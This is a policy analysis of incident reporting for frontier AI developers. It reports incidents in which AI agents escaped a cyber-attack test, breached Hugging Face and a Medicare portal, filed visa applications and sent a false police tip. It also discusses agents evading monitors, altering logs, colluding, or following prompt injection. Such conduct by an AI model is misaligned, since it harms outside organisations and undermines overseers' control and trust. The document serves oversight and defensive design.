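Developers also exchange some information with each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement on this in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three categories of information that they share:

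- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyber attacks.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, so a company can warn its rivals of a weakness without helping them build a better product. The three categories suit attacks on models better than a developer's own mistakes. If agents escaped because a test environment was badly set up, what they did afterwards would probably count as a capability of concern, but the faulty set-up doesn't fit any of the categories very well.

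The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members share each year. The Forum hopes to admit other developers and to explore sharing with governments.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. The Forum disagrees, arguing that broad rules would overwhelm officials with minor reports, and that companies will share less with each other if doing so might legally require them to report. Its worry about volume is reasonable, but its alternative leaves governments dependent on what companies volunteer. Experience in the nuclear industry suggests that near misses are too useful to leave out, although a regulator needn't receive a report of every one if it can inspect the company's own records.

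Others have proposed dedicated channels that would include government. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank improvements in AI security. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper says that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. NIST has a more modest plan for a community in which organisations exchange lessons about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

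### A breach that only staff heard about

In 2023 a hacker stole information from a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff in April of that year but did not tell the public or law enforcement. The New York Times made the breach public in 2024. InformationWeek's *OpenAI's 2023 Breach Raises Questions About AI Industry Transparency* summarises the Times report.

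Executives reportedly decided not to disclose the breach because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. The company also judged that he probably had no link to a foreign government, so it did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Critics replied that a foreign intelligence service could get in the same way, and that even discussions among employees help someone who wants to copy a technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, had worried that its security could not keep out state spies.

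OpenAI's reasons explain why it thought it didn't have to announce the breach, but not how disclosure would have helped an attacker. It could have said that someone had broken into an internal forum, without saying how, and this would not have made a second theft easier. Telling the staff was sensible, but other developers had similar forums and got no warning. SB 53 would not have changed this, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt.

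### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement and was still checking whether it affected customers' data. It did not know whose agent was responsible.

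On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, for which staff had switched off some safety filters. According to Mondaq, OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. This is a strong argument for early disclosure, because Hugging Face published an incomplete account before it knew who the attacker was, and OpenAI then recognised its own role. If Hugging Face had waited, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

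The state laws did not require a report of the incident. Three of SB 53's four triggers require serious harm, which left only the one about deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing in the same month, doubted that it applied, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. With no injuries and limited financial harm, it was also difficult to argue that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They objected to the trigger's design as well, because a developer may have to investigate to establish these things, while a report is meant to tell officials that there is something to investigate. According to GovAI, California's officials later said that the incident did not meet the threshold.

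OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Even a compulsory Californian report would have contained less than OpenAI's own announcement, which left out much of what other developers would want to know, such as how secure the test environment had been and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a simple notice at first and a thorough report once they have dealt with the incident, and that officials have the power to demand missing details.

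### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its old records for similar cases. It found that in June an agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI identified the incident in August and notified the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. These dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian article, puts the notice in the middle of September and says that the agent had also entered three other systems.)

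Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and how the notice arrived. He said the effect on privacy was minor and that the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, accepted that the company should have been much faster. OpenAI had searched 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag items for people to examine. This helps explain why it did not find the June incident until August, but not why it then waited to give notice or why it chose that mailbox.

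An urgent government review then made 18 recommendations, and Australia accepted all of them. One was to consider making developers report AI incidents within a fixed time.

### Anthropic's unnamed systems

Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. On 9 October, Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved. Aydogan's article, which identifies the State Department, appeared on 10 October.

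Hoefer describes another of the incidents, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A false tip can waste officers' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person, so a prompt notice was more useful to the police than a carefully worded public report.

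Leaving out the names protected little in these two cases, because the names soon became public and the incidents revealed no obvious technical weakness. It makes more sense when an agent has found a way into a poorly protected system, as in a case described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one of the firm's tests, a few models mistook a real organisation for a fictional target with the same name and broke into its systems. Irregular says the organisation lacked several common security practices. Naming it could have attracted other intruders, but the firm could safely publish the lesson that testers should keep checking whether their invented names belong to anyone.

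Irregular also left its customers unnamed, which makes incidents harder to count. Several developers had used the test, and some made their own announcements. The firm had to explain that these all concerned the same issue, first disclosed on 30 July. The announcements had no shared reference number, so a reader could easily have counted the issue several times.

### Reasons for waiting and leaving things out

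Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has found an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. He argued that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know when the company does. Singapore's minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, had asked for immediate notification so that governments could understand events as they happened.

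If a company reported every suspicious item in 50 petabytes of records, people would soon stop paying attention. But the organisation receiving a report can often resolve it faster by checking its own logs, and nuclear regulators handle early reports by letting operators correct or retract them. OpenAI's approach also lets the company that caused the incident decide how certain it must be before reporting, which is uncomfortable for everyone else. Lehane himself said that governments should set the deadlines, and he supported common standards like those for reporting software flaws.

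OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named in the findings of its search, and otherwise publishes a general account of what it found and did. This is fair to a small company with a weak system, but less convincing for a government department, because the department may want to avoid embarrassment and the public has a stronger claim to know.

Irregular waited to publish its account until its customers had made their announcements, out of respect for their processes. Some coordination is reasonable, since one company's announcement can reveal another's unfinished investigation. But if every company waits for the others, none can publish until the slowest is ready. Irregular also wants developers to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as transcripts of a model's actions, which would make it easier to help investigators without publishing everything.

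### Fifty-nine incidents

The broadest count so far comes from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. Its ledger covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% came with the exact model and version.

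The ledger can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true delays may be longer. The median also includes the time before anyone noticed an incident, so it doesn't measure how long companies waited to disclose what they knew. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip in Philadelphia and perhaps a week or two to report it. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days before telling Australia. A deadline that starts on discovery, like California's, would shorten only the wait after discovery, so better monitoring would have made more difference in Philadelphia.

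The missing causes are probably a bigger loss than the missing weeks. About 45 of the 59 incidents lack a full account of why they happened. Some of the causes may be weaknesses the developer has yet to correct, and it has good reason to withhold those until it does. That reason weakens with time, and the oldest incidents in the ledger are now more than a year old.

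## Designing a shared reporting system for an AI developer

Most published proposals on AI incidents concern what developers should tell governments or each other, so a developer that wants a common reporting system for its own staff has to infer much of the design from nuclear practice. A split record still seems best for most security events. But the developer has to adapt the criteria for restricting details and plan for its own AI agents reading the reports, which a nuclear plant is unlikely to have considered.

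Suppose the company has four teams. Research trains the models, safety tests them for dangerous behaviour, operations runs the computers, and security keeps intruders out.

### Which security events to include

A simple rule is to include a security event if another team could use the report to correct or avoid a problem. The table applies this rule to five kinds of event. Its divisions are inferred from the nuclear criteria, and no AI law requires them.

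| Event | Open part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted theft of model weights | An unused account still had access to storage; close accounts when projects end | The account, the storage and how security noticed |
| Leaked credentials | Someone pasted an access key into a shared notebook; search your own notebooks | What the key opened, until staff have cancelled it and checked who used it |
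| Insider concern | Usually nothing | Everything, in a separate file for investigators |
| Fault in test isolation | The setting that failed and how to check for it | Which test, how long it was exposed and what the monitoring missed |
| Unauthorised action by an AI agent | The agent's task and the kind of limit it got past | The method, and any outside systems it reached |

Insider concerns are the exception because even a vague open entry could warn the suspect. Some concerns are about the company itself, such as managers ignoring a dangerous test result, and those shouldn't go to a security team that answers to the same managers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear process for whistleblowers promotes accountability and helps prevent the disclosure of trade secrets or misuse of sensitive information. The company therefore needs two confidential routes,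 one to its investigators and one to somebody independent of management, such as a board member.

An unauthorised action by an agent is both a safety event and a security event. Researchers often say that safety protects outsiders from the AI system and security protects the system from outsiders. An agent that escapes from a test and enters another company's server has bypassed a security control and harmed an outsider. At first, staff may not know whether the agent pursued its task too literally or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page (prompt injection). The safety team would normally investigate the first possibility and the security team the second. The developer, like a plant with an unexplained gap in its uranium accounts, should tell both teams before it knows the cause.

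Near misses belong in the system too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. At the AI company, a near miss might be an agent's blocked attempt to make a forbidden connection.

### Whether security needs its own system

The case for a separate security system is stronger at an AI developer than at a fuel plant. A thief can copy files without carrying anything past a guard, and Gekker and colleagues warn that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Each extra reader of a security report therefore adds more risk. Wei and Heim write that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning, but that sharing details of vulnerabilities carries risks. The two kinds of problem can also need different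 remedies. Engineers can often patch a security flaw, whereas a model's unsafe behaviour occurs only some of the time and is harder to remove.

Wei and Heim describe two options, separate reporting systems and a single system that sends each type of incident to the right people, but don't choose between them. They studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They left out security incidents in which outside attackers compromise an AI system, so their study is little help in deciding where to record an attempted theft of model weights.

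The main argument against separation is that the four teams depend on the same equipment. Research may design a test while operations connects the computers, safety runs the agents and security watches the network. A fault in the isolation concerns all four teams, and the person who finds it may not know which team is responsible for it.

Some known lapses also had ordinary causes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post about how developers protect the models they use internally, lists three at Anthropic in March and April of that year. A misconfigured publishing system revealed a model early, the company accidentally exposed some source code, and an unauthorised group reached a limited-release model through a contractor's access. Other teams could learn from these lapses by checking their own settings and contractors' accounts. Three cases are a small sample, though, and the public is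 less likely to hear about a successful theft.

On balance, a developer should use a split record for most events but keep two kinds out of the shared tracker: investigations of a named person, and intrusions still in progress, because the intruder may be reading the tracker. The security team can write the open part of an intrusion's record once the intruder no longer has access.

### Adapting the criteria

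The test is still whether a detail would help someone to steal something, do damage or get past a protection. Applied to an AI developer, it suggests restricting six kinds of detail:

- An unpatched weakness, until staff have corrected every copy of the software. Some weaknesses in models never reach that point, because a filter that blocks one wording of a dangerous request may miss another. The restriction then needs a date on which its owner must decide whether secrecy still helps.
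- Where the weights are, how many copies exist and who can reach them. These facts remain useful to a thief after any single repair.
- Detection rules, such as the volume of outgoing data that sets off an alarm. A thief who knows the limit can copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it.
- A suspect's identity, while the investigation lasts. If the suspect is an AI agent, the open part should normally name the model and version, since other teams may be running it.
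- A third party's systems, including its name and any weakness an agent found there. The third party itself should hear at once.
- Dangerous capability details, such as the steps a model gave for making a virus more infectious. These stay restricted even after engineers have corrected the model, because the steps would still work. The open part can say what kind of request got through.

The detection limit matters more for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant. A stocktake may reveal a theft of uranium because the material is missing. Someone who steals model weights can copy them and leave the originals on the company's computers, so the only sign of theft may be outbound network traffic.

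The system should treat commercial secrets separately from security-sensitive details. A company may reasonably hide a training method from its rivals, but that is no reason to hide it from a regulator or its own safety team. If a restriction exists to prevent commercial harm, staff should record that reason and the name of an owner outside the security team. Otherwise staff will start using security markings for ordinary business worries, since colleagues hesitate to question those markings.

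The two grounds sometimes overlap, because a hostile state may want a training method as much as a competitor does. The record can then list both grounds, each with its own harm and review date. If the company later publishes the method at a conference, neither ground applies any longer.

### What a nuclear plant has and a developer lacks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear method won't work for AI. Apart from the presence of AI agents, four differences matter most for incident reporting.

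An AI developer has no operating licence to lose and no government inspector on site. Ortega (2025) notes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear power plant after the Three Mile Island accident. The nearest equivalent in AI is the "embedded assessment", in which independent evaluators work inside a company with much the same access as an employee.

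*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two embedded assessments. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved. The results are encouraging, but an evaluator who needs the developer's invitation is in a weaker position than an inspector.

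Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, if other measures failed, to a government body. Evaluators with this kind of access could also check the restricted incident records for overmarking, which would make up for some of the missing inspections.

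An AI developer also has no legal category like Safeguards Information, so its markings depend mostly on contracts and company rules. Trade-secret law gives some protection, and a court has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. But that law only protects information with commercial value, and a list of unmonitored servers may have none. The developer also writes its own criteria for marking information and can widen them at any time, so it should show them to all staff and to any outside evaluator.

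"Cleared" therefore means less at a developer than at a plant. Gekker and colleagues say ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. They propose adapting government vetting for people with access to sensitive models, but warn that excessive controls can slow research and put off talented staff. Limiting restricted reports to a small group chosen by task would require less vetting overall than letting everyone at the company read them.

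AI systems also change much faster than nuclear plants. Gekker and colleagues expect that some vulnerabilities found today will be irrelevant within months. Review dates should therefore be days or weeks away, and each record should give the exact model version and settings, because the system may no longer exist when someone investigates. EU rules require some logs to be kept for at least six months, but that may not be long enough to reconstruct an attack that built up slowly.

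The last difference is that staff move between rival developers and take what they have read with them. According to some of the works in Hatz's review, secrecy may not last in such conditions. One argues that AI developers would leak key ideas even with security as tight as that of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. It is safest to assume, when writing the open part, that a competitor will hear about it within a year. Little would be lost if the competitor learned a lesson about a faulty setting. Staff should lose access to restricted parts when they change teams or announce that they are leaving, since they no longer need it for their work.

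### AI agents as readers

An agent that writes code or summarises reports may need access to the company's internal trackers. If it can read every entry, it can read a report explaining how another agent got past a monitor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats internal models as possible insider threats, which might, for example, try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Even an agent with no bad intentions may use a way round a restriction if it reads about one while trying to finish a job.

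*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 23 experts about how to report attacks against AI agents. It warns that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. An attacker might also exploit a weakness in an agent that writes or analyses reports and get it to disclose their contents. These warnings are mostly not based on real cases, but the precautions take fairly little effort.

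The following rules are inferences from those warnings and from the need-to-know principle:

1. Give every agent its own identity and permissions. If it borrows an engineer's login, it can read whatever the engineer can.
2. Keep agents out of the restricted part by default, and keep agents under test out of the open entries about tests as well.
3. Exclude both parts from the data used to train models.
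4. Store logs where agents can add entries but can't change or delete them.
5. Keep text from an attack, such as a web page with hidden instructions, in a sealed attachment. An agent that summarised the report might otherwise follow the instructions.

The second rule means that an entry can be open to all staff but closed to some agents, so the tracker needs separate access settings for staff and agents. This may annoy engineers who rely on an agent to search old incidents, but they could still use an agent that has no connection to the test environments.

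A complete ban on agents in investigations would be impractical. At OpenAI, the outside investigators had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A developer could give an agent access to the logs of a single case, on a computer with no outside connection, and have people check a sample of its conclusions. A model assessing other models might also collude with them, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using a different model from the one under investigation probably reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

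### A test environment with outside access

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon, an operations engineer sets up an environment to test how well agents can carry out cyber attacks. He copies the settings from an ordinary environment, including one that lets computers fetch software updates from the internet. On Monday afternoon, a researcher notices that an agent has installed a program it shouldn't have been able to get. By then, the environment has had outside network access for three days.

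Operations cuts the connection within minutes. Before shutting down the agents, staff save the agents' instructions, memory and tool-use records, some of which would otherwise be lost. By Tuesday morning, the logs suggest that the agents reached only a public software library. The company has a monitor for outgoing connections, but nobody had extended it to the new environment.

The table shows who might see what, and when.

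| Audience | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Copied settings can include an outside connection; how to find and remove it | Monday, by 6 p.m. |
| Cleared safety staff | Everything relevant to the investigation, including the environment, the models, the logs and the gap in monitoring | Monday, as soon as operations has cut the connection |
| The board | The type of test, the three days, what the agents seem to have reached, what nobody knows yet and who is in charge | Tuesday morning, with an update after the investigation |
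| The regulator | The same summary first, then a full report with the cause, the monitoring gap and the corrections | Tuesday, by 4 p.m.; full report within 60 days |
| Peer companies | The setting, the software it belongs to and how to check for it | Thursday, after the company has checked its own environments |
| The public | The type of test, the model, the three days, the cause and what the agents reached | Within 30 days, once the monitor covers every environment |

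The deadlines are judgement calls, although Ortega also proposes 24 hours for telling the government, and nuclear regulators allow about 60 days for a full report. California's law probably would not require any report, but the federal guidance of October 2026 would encourage one.

The message to all staff goes out before anyone knows what the agents did, because other environments may also be open. It leaves out that the outgoing traffic went unnoticed for three days, because a thief inside the company would learn that some traffic could go unnoticed for a whole weekend. Staff should learn this once the monitor covers every environment, and no later than the day of the public account, because they would have good reason to resent reading it first in a newspaper.

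Cleared safety staff need the full record because they have to judge whether the agents deliberately looked for a way out or used the connection by chance. The security team can tell them what left the network, but it is less likely to recognise unusual behaviour by a model. The board needs only enough information, without the logs, to decide whether to stop similar tests until the company has checked the other environments.

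In the test results, a detailed account of which attacks the model can carry out is a dangerous capability detail, and the overall score may be a commercial secret of interest to competitors. Cleared safety staff and the regulator should be able to see both. Peers don't need either to check a network setting, so the company can leave both out of the warning without making it less useful.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar division for models that companies use internally, between a high-level public report, redacted where necessary, and fuller confidential reports for evaluators and regulators. The proposal leaves out other developers, who may have copied the same settings. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement may not cover a faulty setting, so the company may have to call other developers' security teams directly.

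If the logs show on Wednesday that an agent entered another company's server, notifying that company becomes most urgent. The security team should telephone it the same day with the times, the network addresses the agent used and the files it opened. The team can explain the agent's behaviour later. The regulator should also get an update that day, but the public account may have to wait until the other company has secured its server. Most staff still don't need to know the company's name.

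### What researchers propose for reporting outside the company

Ortega's proposal is the closest to nuclear regulation, and borrows from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three stages. Before releasing a model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose national security risks. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument is an incident, and the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency can then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the causes and require all relevant developers to improve their protections.

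The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on harm. Ortega cites an American reactor whose operator notified the NRC in 2024 after a containment barrier had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown. If the AI company had claimed that agents under test could not reach the internet, the copied setting would have been an incident even if no agent had used the connection.

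Ortega's paper covers only models already released to the public, so it would have to be extended to internal tests, which he says is possible in principle. Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim creates more events to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the cases before release and insist on certain broad claims. This might work, but the agency would need experts who could tell which claims were missing.

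Wei and Heim are more cautious about combining purposes. They found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning and accountability, because people are less candid when they fear a penalty. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the American aviation regulator and has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA's similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, where companies compete fiercely and there are hardly any unions to help run such a system.

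The railway figures and some developers' own promises are reasons not to rely on voluntary reports alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's commitment as vague because the company says only that it "aims to" share information with governments about a serious unmitigated risk. There are so few leading developers that the system would have a large gap if even one did not take part. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a fuller standard. It judges countries partly on whether they have an official reporting channel, legal duties, coverage of near misses and formal arrangements for sharing information among institutions or telling the public.

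Gekker and colleagues propose that companies share information through a dedicated centre like those in finance and energy, with tiers of access and enforceable rules about how members use what they receive. They point out that the centre would be a valuable target because it would hold information about several companies' weaknesses. Members could reduce the danger by sending only the lesson and the remedy, as in the message to peers above, and keeping the evidence within the company.

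Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. They note that an attacker might cause an incident just to make the victim reveal secrets in its report. For widely shared reports, they favour broad categories over written accounts, with enough reports in each category to hide any one company's identity. Even then, a competitor could submit carefully chosen reports and compare them with the published totals to learn about someone else's incident.

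Categories alone would leave out too much detail in a case like the open test environment. An analyst could use "network misconfiguration" to count such faults, but an engineer at another company wouldn't know from it to check the setting for software updates. A sentence naming that setting would let the engineer know where to look without revealing anything about the model, the test or the three days.
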